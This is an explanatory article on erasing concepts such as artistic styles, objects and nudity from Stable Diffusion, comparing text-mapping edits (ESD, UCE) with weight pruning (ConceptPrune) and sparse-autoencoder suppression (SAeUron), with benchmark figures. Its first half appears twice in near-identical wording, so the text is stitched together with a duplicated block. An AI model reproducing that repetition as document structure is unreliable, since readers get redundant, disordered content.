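# Erasing concepts from image generators by pruning neurons or removing sparse-autoencoder features

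## How a diffusion model produces a concept and where it can be removed

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of content. It is needed because developers train these generators on billions of captioned pictures scraped from the web, so the models can imitate living artists and produce pornography, sometimes when users haven't asked for it.

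Training a model on cleaned data takes a lot of compute and doesn't fully remove a concept. Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model whose version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data without explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that when version 2.0 was run on a standard set of risky prompts, a nudity detector still flagged 417 pictures, compared with 796 for the earlier version 1.4. A filter on finished pictures takes little compute, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch it off. This is why researchers want to change what the trained model itself can draw.

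Most erasure methods act on the learned mapping from words to visual content. A smaller group acts deeper inside the image network. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) sets to zero the weights that a concept relies on. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) suppresses the features that a sparse autoencoder finds for the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the image network's internal values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Whether someone can still get the removed concept by asking for it in a different way depends on where the model stores the ability to draw it.

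### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced to save computing time. The model works on a small array called the latent instead of on pixels. A separate image autoencoder, trained beforehand, has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. In the paper's text-to-image model, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 256 by 256 colour picture becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position, about a fiftieth of the data. The compression mostly removes detail that the eye barely notices, and the latent still determines what the picture shows.

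Training is a guessing exercise. The developers take the latent of a training picture, mix in random noise to a degree set by a step number $t$, and give the noisy latent $z_t$ to a network along with the caption $c$. The network has to predict the noise $\epsilon$, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

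Generation reverses this process, starting from a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the latent, the sampling program subtracts part of that prediction, and these steps repeat, typically about 50 times, until a clean latent remains for the decoder. Like the prompt, the starting latent is an input. It doesn't have to be random, because latent inversion can compute one from an existing picture.

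A prompt on its own steers this process rather weakly, so practically all systems strengthen it with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the conditioning at random with an empty token, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each step of generation the sampler obtains both predictions and combines them:

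$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

With $w = 0$, this is the ordinary conditioned prediction. A larger $w$ pushes the latent further in the direction in which the prompt changes the prediction, which makes the pictures more faithful to the prompt and less varied. The second term matters for erasure because the same network computes it without a prompt. To remove noise sensibly in this case, the network must encode a good deal of information about how things look that it can use without a prompt.

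### One block of the U-Net

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it. Chavhan and colleagues describe its building block as convolutional layers around transformer layers, each of which has self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward layer. The block holds a vector of numbers at every position of the grid. In the blocks that Cywiński and Deja study, the grid is 16 by 16 and each vector has 1,280 entries.

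Self-attention lets each position in the image use information from all the others, which keeps a cat's two ears consistent. Self-attention does not use the text prompt directly.

Cross-attention is where the text enters. A text encoder has already turned the prompt into one vector per token. The layer multiplies each image vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to obtain a query, and each text vector by matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ to obtain a key and a value:

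$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The match between a position's query and a token's key determines how much of that token's value the position receives. A patch where fur is forming may match "cat" strongly and "sofa" hardly at all. *PIU* (2026), a paper on erasing people's identities, points out that the conditioning reaches the latent only through the key and value matrices, which makes them a tempting place to intervene.

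The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, with no text input of its own:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h$$

By this point the vector $z$ already contains whatever cross-attention brought in. (Rombach and colleagues list the feed-forward layer before cross-attention. Since the network stacks many such blocks, text that enters one reaches the feed-forward layer of the next, and the order changes little here.)

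In their paper on erasing concepts, Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, one with the word "car" in the prompt and one without, and mapped what the attention layers contributed. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention contributed in both cases. This comparison covers one pair of pictures and one part of the network, so it illustrates the difference between the layers without proving it, but the whole case for intervening downstream of the text depends on this kind of observation.

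An activation, such as the entry $h_j$ above, is a value that exists only while the network processes a particular input, and it differs from step to step and from position to position. A neuron is the unit that computes an entry like $h_j$. A weight is a stored number that is the same for every picture. The entry of $W_2$ in row $i$ and column $j$, for example, sets how strongly neuron $j$ feeds output $i$. Editing a weight changes the model's file once, while an activation has to be edited again at every step of every generation. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, the "skilled neurons" of ConceptPrune are single weights.

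There are too many concepts for each to have its own neurons. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, cite a count of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can mimic. That already exceeds the 1,280 entries of an activation vector, and it leaves out objects and people. Training can still fit the concepts in by representing each as a mixture of many entries and letting the mixtures overlap. This works tolerably well because any one picture contains few concepts. Researchers call a neuron that takes part in several mixtures polysemantic. Setting one to zero harms every concept that uses it. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, argue that because some weight edits disregard polysemantic neurons, they distort a model when applied one after another.

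The same paper notes that most evaluations of training-based erasure use U-Nets. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use transformers instead, and U-Net results do not necessarily apply to them.

### Erasing the text mapping

Two methods from 2023 are the usual baselines. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the network until its prediction for the concept's name matches what the original network would predict with guidance reversed to steer away from the concept. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) computes new key and value matrices directly, in under a minute and without training. With the new matrices, the concept's name produces the keys and values that a harmless phrase used to produce, while a list of other phrases keeps its old ones.

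In symbols, UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

where $E$ holds the text vectors to erase, $c_i^{*}$ is the substitute for each (the name of an artist might become "art") and $P$ holds the vectors to preserve. The formula makes the limits of the approach easy to see. It fixes what happens to the listed vectors. A vector that evokes the same concept but points elsewhere in the text space is under no such constraint, and the self-attention and feed-forward layers, which turn the incoming values into fur or brushstrokes, stay exactly as they were.

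ESD is harder to classify because it has two variants. ESD-x edits the text mapping by fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. ESD-u also removed traits of Van Gogh from many other styles. They therefore recommended ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which has to be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Comparisons with ESD are hard to interpret unless they specify the variant. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both ESD and UCE as comparison methods, and its ESD variant is ESD-x.

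ConceptPrune and SAeUron take the approach of ESD-u further, with more selective tools. If the parts of the model that draw a cat are gone, it should not matter how the cat was requested. But those parts are shared, as the polysemantic neurons show, so removing a concept thoroughly may remove others too. Both methods also locate their targets by running text prompts and looking at what responds. A concept requested in another way could in principle rely on weights or features that the prompts did not identify.

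### Three meanings of "conditioning-independent"

Conditioning is any input that steers generation. An erasure is conditioning-independent if it works no matter which input someone uses to request the concept. Papers claim this in at least three senses, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the mildest sense, which concerns wording, the concept should stay away when the prompt paraphrases it, only implies it, or consists of adversarial text that a tester has optimised to bring it back. The baselines do badly even by this standard. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tested nine erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, with adversarial prompts. The share of pictures free of the erased concept fell below 60% for every method, and UCE's share fell from over 90% to under 50%.

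Erasure that holds for every input channel is a stricter requirement, because users can also supply a learned embedding (a text-like vector fitted to a few pictures), an image prompt fed in through an added adapter, or a starting latent obtained by inversion. None of these has to use the words that the eraser targeted. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested erased models with text, learned embeddings and inverted latents, and concluded that current methods disrupt the alignment of text and image rather than fully erasing concepts. They tested two levels of access. In the white-box setting, the tester computes the embedding or latent on the erased model itself, and in the black-box setting, on a standard model of the same architecture.

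In the most demanding sense, a concept is erased only if it stays erased when someone has the weights and can alter them. Gandikota and colleagues claimed this for ESD in 2023, writing that a user with access to the weights could not circumvent it and that the edited model was safe to distribute. SAeUron leaves the original weights untouched and inserts its autoencoder between two blocks during generation, so, as Kumar and colleagues object, deleting the autoencoder restores the original model. Such an erasure could be undone in a minute even if it blocked every input channel. Zeroed weights stay zero in the file that people download, but that doesn't show whether further training could restore the concept.

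### Measures and test sets

UnlearnCanvas is the main test set for styles and objects. Zhang and colleagues took 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to render each one in 60 artistic styles. SAeUron's evaluation uses 50 of the styles and all 20 objects. Because each picture has both a style label and an object label, a tester can erase a style and check the effect on objects, or the reverse. The benchmark includes a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on these pictures and classifiers for checking its output. The style classifier is right about 98% of the time on the fine-tuned model's output. The corresponding figure for WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, was 56.7%, which is too low to distinguish successful erasure from classifier error.

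Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images requested with the erased concept in which the classifier does not find it. Retain accuracy is the share of images of other concepts that it still classifies correctly: in-domain (IRA) if they belong to the same domain as the erased one, such as other styles after the erasure of a style, and cross-domain (CRA) if they belong to the other, such as objects after the erasure of a style. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues report these averages for the two baselines:

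| | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Style erased: UA | 98.58% | 98.40% |
| Style erased: IRA | 80.97% | 60.22% |
| Style erased: CRA | 93.96% | 47.71% |
| Object erased: UA | 92.15% | 94.31% |
| Object erased: IRA | 55.78% | 39.35% |
| Object erased: CRA | 44.23% | 34.67% |
| FID | 65.55 | 182.01 |

The two methods score equally well on UA, but UCE lowers retain accuracy far more. Both methods lower it severely when they erase an object.

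FID values can only be compared within the same set-up. The UCE paper reports an FID of 15.09 on everyday captions from the COCO dataset after 100 artists were erased and many others explicitly preserved, only slightly above the unedited model's 14.49. With 500 artists erased, it rises to 72.40. The paper also reports a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

After ESD erases an object, the model tends to produce vague textures that the classifier labels "sea" or "trees", so erasing "sea" itself gets a low unlearning accuracy (UA). A high UA also does not mean that the model behaves as if it had never learned the concept. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared erased models with models never trained on the style.

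## How a diffusion model produces a concept and where it can be removed

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen object, artistic style, person or kind of content. It is needed because developers train these generators on billions of captioned pictures scraped from the web, and the models can then imitate living artists and produce pornography, sometimes when users didn't request it.

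Cleaning the training data is expensive and removes a concept only partly. Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. Its version 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on data filtered for explicit images. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran that version on a standard set of risky prompts in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, a nudity detector still flagged 417 pictures, compared with 796 for version 1.4. A filter on finished pictures is inexpensive, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch it off. Researchers are therefore interested in changing what the trained model itself can generate.

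Most erasure methods work on the text mapping, the learned link from words to visual content. A smaller family acts further inside the image network. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2024) sets to zero the weights that a concept relies on. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) suppresses the features that a sparse autoencoder finds for the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the image network's internal values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Whether removing a concept inside the image network blocks every way of asking for it depends on where the ability to draw it is located.

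### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing time. It works on a small array called the latent instead of on pixels. The encoder of a separate image autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses a picture into a latent, and the decoder turns a latent back into a picture. In the paper's text-to-image model, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position, about a fiftieth of the data. The encoder mostly discards detail that the eye barely notices.

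Training is a guessing exercise. The developers take the latent of a training picture, mix in random noise to a degree set by a step number $t$, and give the noisy latent $z_t$ to a network along with the caption $c$. The network has to predict the noise $\epsilon$, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

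Generation starts with a latent of pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, and the sampling program subtracts part of the predicted noise. These two steps repeat, often about 50 times, until a clean latent remains for the decoder. The starting latent is an input, like the prompt, and it need not be random, since latent inversion can compute one from an existing picture.

A prompt on its own steers this process rather weakly, so systems like Stable Diffusion strengthen it with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the conditioning at random with an empty token, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At each step of generation the sampler obtains both predictions and combines them:

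$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary conditioned prediction. A larger $w$ pushes the latent further in the direction in which the prompt changes the prediction, so the pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less. The second term matters for erasure because the same network that follows prompts also removes noise sensibly without one. It must therefore hold a good deal of knowledge about how things look that it can use without a prompt.

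### One block of the U-Net

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it. Chavhan and colleagues describe its building block as convolutional layers around transformer layers. Each transformer layer contains self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward layer. The block holds a vector of numbers at every position of the grid. In the blocks that Cywiński and Deja study, the grid is 16 by 16 and each vector has 1,280 entries.

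Self-attention lets each position use information from all the others, which helps keep a cat's two ears consistent. It does not use the text directly.

Cross-attention is where the text enters. A text encoder has already turned the prompt into one vector per token. The layer multiplies each image vector by a matrix $W_Q$ to obtain a query, and each text vector by matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ to obtain a key and a value:

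$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

How closely a position's query matches a token's key determines how much of that token's value the position receives. A patch where fur is forming may match "cat" strongly and "sofa" hardly at all. *PIU* (2026), a paper on erasing people's identities, points out that the conditioning reaches the latent only through the key and value matrices, which makes them a tempting place to intervene.

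The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, with no text input of its own:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 z), \qquad z' = W_2 h$$

By this point the vector $z$ already contains whatever cross-attention brought in. (Rombach and colleagues list the feed-forward layer before cross-attention. Since the network stacks many such blocks, text that enters one reaches the feed-forward layer of the next, and the order changes little here.)

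Gandikota and colleagues generated two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it, and mapped what the attention layers contributed. Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the word was present, while self-attention contributed to the car in both cases. One pair of pictures and one part of the network can illustrate this difference but not prove it, though the case for working downstream of the text is based on this kind of observation.

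An activation is a temporary value that the network computes while processing a particular input, such as the entry $h_j$ above. It varies by step and position. A neuron is the unit that computes such an entry. A weight is a stored number that is the same for every picture. For example, the entry of $W_2$ in row $i$ and column $j$ sets how strongly neuron $j$ feeds output $i$. Editing a weight changes the model's file once, while an edit to an activation has to be repeated at every step of every generation. Papers use these terms inconsistently, and the "skilled neurons" of ConceptPrune are single weights.

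A diffusion model represents too many concepts for each to have its own neurons. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, cite a count of more than 1,800 artistic styles that diffusion models can mimic, which exceeds the 1,280 entries of an activation vector even without counting objects or people. Training can still fit the concepts in if each corresponds to a mixture of many entries and the mixtures overlap. This works tolerably well because any one picture contains few concepts. Researchers call a neuron that takes part in several mixtures polysemantic, and setting it to zero affects every concept that uses it. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, argue that some weight edits distort a model when applied one after another because they disregard polysemantic neurons.

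The same paper notes that most evaluations of training-based erasure use U-Nets. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use transformers instead, so the results may not carry over to them.

### Erasing the text mapping

Two methods from 2023 are the usual baselines. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the network until its prediction for the concept's name matches what the original network would predict with guidance reversed to point away from the concept. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) computes new key and value matrices directly, without training, in under a minute. With these matrices, the concept's name produces the keys and values that a harmless phrase used to produce, while a list of other phrases keeps its original keys and values.

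In symbols, UCE looks for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

where $E$ holds the text vectors to erase, $c_i^{*}$ is the substitute for each (the name of an artist might become "art") and $P$ holds the vectors to preserve. The formula makes the limits of the approach easy to see. It sets targets for the listed vectors only. A vector that evokes the same concept but points elsewhere in the text space may escape the edit, and the self-attention and feed-forward layers, which turn the incoming values into fur or brushstrokes, stay exactly as they were.

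ESD is harder to classify because it has two variants. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers and so edits the text mapping, while ESD-u fine-tunes the other layers. Gandikota and colleagues found that ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and hardly changed other artists' styles, whereas ESD-u also removed traits of Van Gogh from many other styles. They therefore recommended ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for nudity, which has to be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A comparison with "ESD" is hard to interpret without knowing which variant was used. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both ESD and UCE as comparison methods, and its ESD variant is ESD-x.

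ConceptPrune and SAeUron take ESD-u's approach further, with more selective tools. The argument for them is that if the machinery that draws a cat is gone, it should not matter how the cat was requested. But concepts share this machinery, so removing one thoroughly may remove others too. Both methods also choose what to remove by running text prompts and checking which neurons or features respond. A concept requested by another route could in principle rely on weights or features that those prompts did not identify.

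### Three meanings of "conditioning-independent"

Conditioning is any input that steers generation. An erasure is conditioning-independent if the concept stays erased whichever input someone uses to request it. The claim that an erasure is conditioning-independent can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

In the mildest sense, the concept should stay absent however the prompt is worded, whether it paraphrases the concept, only implies it, or consists of adversarial text optimised to bring it back. The baselines do badly even by this standard. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tested nine erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, with adversarial prompts. The share of images free of the erased concept fell below 60% for every method, and for UCE it fell from over 90% to under 50%.

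Independence of the input channel is a stricter requirement, because users can also supply a learned embedding (a text-like vector fitted to one or more pictures), an image prompt fed in through an added adapter, or a starting latent obtained by inversion. These inputs need not use the words that the erasure targeted. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested erased models with text, learned embeddings and inverted latents, and concluded that current methods disrupt the alignment of text and image without fully erasing concepts. In their white-box setting, the tester computes the embedding or latent on the erased model itself, and in their black-box setting, on a standard model of the same architecture.

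In the most demanding sense, an erasure holds against someone who has the weights and can alter them. Gandikota and colleagues claimed this for ESD in 2023, writing that a user with access to the weights could not circumvent it and that the edited model was safe to distribute. Whether an erasure holds in this sense depends heavily on how the developer installs it. SAeUron leaves the original weights untouched and inserts its autoencoder between two blocks during generation, so, as Kumar and colleagues object, deleting the autoencoder restores the original model. That would be true even if the erasure blocked every input channel. Weights zeroed by pruning stay zero in the file that people download, but this doesn't show whether further training could bring the concept back.

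### Measures and test sets

UnlearnCanvas is a widely used test set for erasing styles and objects. Zhang and colleagues took 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object and used a commercial service to render every one in 60 artistic styles. Each picture has a style label and an object label, so a tester can erase a style and check whether the model can still generate the objects, or the reverse. The benchmark supplies a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on these pictures and classifiers to judge what it generates. The style classifier is right about 98% of the time on images from a model fine-tuned this way. With WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, the corresponding figure was as low as 56.7%, which would make it hard to tell a successful erasure from a classifier error. The evaluation of SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas covers 50 styles and all 20 objects.

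Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images requested with the erased concept in which the classifier does not find it. Retain accuracy is the share of images of other concepts that it still classifies correctly: in-domain (IRA) for concepts of the same kind, such as other styles after the erasure of a style, and cross-domain (CRA) for concepts of the other kind, such as objects after the erasure of a style. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues report these averages for the two baselines:

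| | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Style erased: UA | 98.58% | 98.40% |
| Style erased: IRA | 80.97% | 60.22% |
| Style erased: CRA | 93.96% | 47.71% |
| Object erased: UA | 92.15% | 94.31% |
| Object erased: IRA | 55.78% | 39.35% |
| Object erased: CRA | 44.23% | 34.67% |
| FID | 65.55 | 182.01 |

The two methods do equally well on UA, but UCE lowers the retain accuracies far more. Erasing an object badly damages the rest of the model with either method.

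FID values are only meaningful within one set-up. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues report an FID of 15.09 after erasing 100 artists, only slightly above the unedited model's 14.49. They used everyday captions from the COCO dataset and explicitly preserved 900 other artists. With 500 artists erased, FID rises to 72.40. They also report a CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

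UA also has limitations. After ESD erases an object, the model tends to produce vague textures that the classifier labels "sea" or "trees", so erasing "sea" itself scores poorly. A high UA also does not mean that the model behaves as if it had never learned the concept. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares erased models with models trained without the style. When prompted with Monet's name, the models trained without his style still painted in a recognisable manner, a broad mix of red and blue watercolours, while models edited with ESD produced nearly style-neutral pictures. UA counts the neutral pictures as a success, and they are one for an artist who wants the imitation to stop. They are less convincing as evidence that the knowledge is gone, since the name evidently still triggers a special response.

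The usual measure in recovery tests is the attack success rate, the share of recovery attempts in which the erased concept reappears. It depends on how hard the tester tried and on who or what judges the images, so rates from different attacks are not comparable. Weng and colleagues use the concept reproduction rate (CRR), the share of generated images in which an object detector finds the erased concept. On plain prompts for ten everyday object classes, the CRR was 96.1% for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 26.5% for ESD and 18.5% for UCE. The ESD and UCE results are worse than the UA figures for objects would suggest. The models and concepts differ, and the classifier used for UA picks the best label for the whole image, whereas the detector used for CRR can find a concept that occupies only a corner of it.

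I2P (inappropriate image prompts) tests for offensive content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures with 26 keywords and collected the 4,703 prompts behind the top results. The prompts cover seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures from these prompts 39% of the time, though only 1.5% of the prompts are toxic in their wording. A list of forbidden words would therefore catch very few of them, so I2P is well suited to testing whether an erasure still works when the prompt never names the concept. Classifying the resulting pictures is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues object that no ground truth separates safe pictures from unsafe ones, and Schramowski and colleagues put the false positive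 rate of their combined classifiers at roughly 9%.

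## Finding and zeroing the weights a concept depends on

ConceptPrune grew out of research on language models, where some neurons in the feed-forward layers respond strongly during one kind of task, and damaging them especially hurts performance on that task. Chavhan and colleagues looked for such neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and removed concepts by zeroing the weights attached to them. The method involves no training. A developer runs the model on a short list of prompts, records the activations and edits the weights once. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a successor to the method, reports that this takes about five minutes of GPU time per concept.

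### How ConceptPrune scores weights

The developer writes two lists of prompts that are the same except that only the target list includes the concept. To erase Van Gogh's style, the target list might include "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and the reference list "a cat", with both lists covering the same everyday objects. To erase an object, the target might be "a golf ball in a garden" and the reference "a garden". Both prompts in a pair use the same random seed, so they start from the same noise and any difference between their activations comes from the wording.

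Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 feed-forward layers. ConceptPrune edits only the second matrix of each, the $W_2$ that turns the activations $h$ into the layer's output. At each denoising step $t$, the developer records $h$ at every grid position for every target prompt and stacks the results into a matrix $H_t^{*}$ with one column per neuron. The reference prompts yield a second matrix, $H_t$. Each weight then gets a score from either matrix:

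$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert H_j \rVert_2$$

Here $H_j$ is the column for neuron $j$, and its norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A weight scores low if it is tiny or its neuron is nearly inactive, even when the other factor is large. This is the Wanda score, which was developed for shrinking language models. Wanda deletes the lowest-scoring weights because the model can do without them, and it compares weights within a row because they all feed the same output. ConceptPrune also compares weights within a row, but it deletes the highest-scoring ones.

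A weight counts as a skilled neuron at step $t$ if its target score is among the top $k$% of its row and higher than its reference score. The ranking alone would include many weights that the model needs for any cat in any style, and the comparison with the reference score filters these out. Both scores contain the same factor $|W_{ij}|$, so the comparison depends only on whether neuron $j$ is more active with the concept than without it. All the weights leaving a neuron therefore pass or fail the comparison together, and the size of a weight affects only its rank.

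Take a row with four weights and set $k$ to 50%, so that two weights can make the cut:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Activation norm, target prompts | 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Activation norm, reference prompts | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Target score | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reference score | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| In the top half of target scores? | yes | yes | no | no |
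| Target score above reference score? | no | yes | no | no |

Only the second weight passes both tests, so the row becomes (0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.4). The first weight contributes a lot to pictures with the concept but even more to pictures without it, so it stays. A ranking by size alone would have put the second weight third out of four.

So far this covers one denoising step. Suppose that at the next step the target norms are (4, 3, 3, 1) and the reference norms are the same as before. The target scores are now 2.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The first two weights lead the row again, and this time both beat their reference scores, so both qualify. ConceptPrune takes the union of the masks from the early steps:

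$$\hat W = W \odot \neg\,(M_1 \vee M_2 \vee \dots \vee M_{\hat t})$$

where $M_s$ marks the skilled neurons at the $s$-th step, $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". A weight that qualifies at any one of these steps becomes zero for good, and the example row ends up as (0, 0, 0.1, 0.4). For styles and objects, Chavhan and colleagues set $k$ to 2% and take the union over the first 10 of 50 steps. For nudity they use 1% and nine steps. They found that ten steps were enough in most cases, and they suggest that the model settles style and objects early and adds fine detail later.

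The rule is rather permissive. A neuron passes the comparison even if it is only slightly more active with the concept, perhaps by chance, and the union gives it ten opportunities to pass. The percentage keeps the cut small.

### Results in 2024

The skilled neurons make up 1% to 3% of the feed-forward weights that ConceptPrune considers, or about 0.12% of all the model's weights. Chavhan and colleagues also did the opposite, zeroing the weights whose reference score was the higher of the two. In their sample pictures, the object then disappeared and Van Gogh's style remained. This suggests that the comparison separates style from content, though they show it only with examples.

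For styles, ConceptPrune tests Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí, with 50 prompts for each made from painting titles and the artist's name. The average CLIP score fell from 42.1 to 26.9, compared with 34.1 for ESD and 32.8 for UCE. The edited model's picture matched the prompt less well than the original model's in 94% of cases, compared with 49% for ESD and 44% for UCE. This count includes any drop, however small, and an edit that did nothing to the style could reach about 50% by chance, so the average is more informative. ConceptPrune's stronger erasure came with somewhat worse pictures in general. On COCO captions, FID rose from 14.5 to 16.9, while ESD and UCE stayed below 16.

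On the 4,703 I2P prompts, the number of images in which a detector found nudity fell from 796 to 47. This is a 94% reduction, compared with 88% for ESD and just under 86% for UCE.

The object tests used Imagenette, ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection, such as golf balls, churches and garbage trucks. After erasing a class, Chavhan and colleagues generated 500 pictures per class and labelled them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On average, it recognised the erased object in 1.8% of pictures and the other objects in 80.4%. UCE did almost as well, with 2.7% and 80.2%, and ESD did worse, with 12.5% and 66.9%. So on ordinary prompts for single objects, pruning has no real advantage over UCE's edits to the text mapping. The case for pruning depends on its results with adversarial prompts and other inputs.

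Erasing "English springer", a breed of spaniel, also removed a few related dog breeds. The choice of reference may explain this. The method compares a springer in a garden with an empty garden, so neurons for fur, muzzles and dogs in general are more active on the target side, as are any neurons specific to springers. This comparison therefore can't distinguish the two groups. Including other dogs in the reference list might have preserved the related breeds, but the developer would have had to decide in advance which related concepts matter.

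The weights this procedure finds depend on which prompts are contrasted. In another experiment, prompts about men were the target and prompts about women the reference, or the reverse, and removing the weights it found switched the apparent gender of the people in the pictures. Across 35 professions, the switch worked in 87% of cases on average. Some of the failures involved professions that the model strongly associates with one gender, such as carpenter and secretary, where the person sometimes vanished from the picture. Switching gender also required removing more weights, with $k$ at 5% and a union over 20 steps.

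### Later runs of the same method

Other groups have since run ConceptPrune, usually as a baseline or a target. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the original experiment in *Roots Beneath the Cut*, a paper mainly about restoring pruned weights. They kept the original settings and model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, but tested twelve classes, six from Imagenette and six new.

| | Chavhan and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 |
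|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 10 | 12 |
| Erased object still recognised | 1.8% | 8% (93% before pruning) |
| Other objects recognised | 80.4% | 80% (93% before pruning) |
| Style pictures that match the prompt less well than the original's | 94% | 82% |
| FID on COCO after erasing a style | 16.9 (14.5 before pruning) | 21.45 (18.4 before pruning) |

The erasure still works, but less completely than in the original paper. On average, the classifier found the erased object in 8% of the pictures, but the rate varied widely between classes. Chain saws disappeared entirely, while the classifier still found a starfish in 32% of the pictures and a spider web in 22%. Golf balls, one of the original ten classes, stayed at 16%.

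The rerun is more informative about damage because it gives the accuracy before pruning. Removing one object lowered the share of other objects correctly recognised from 93% to 80% on average, even though most of them are as unrelated to it as starfish are to school buses.

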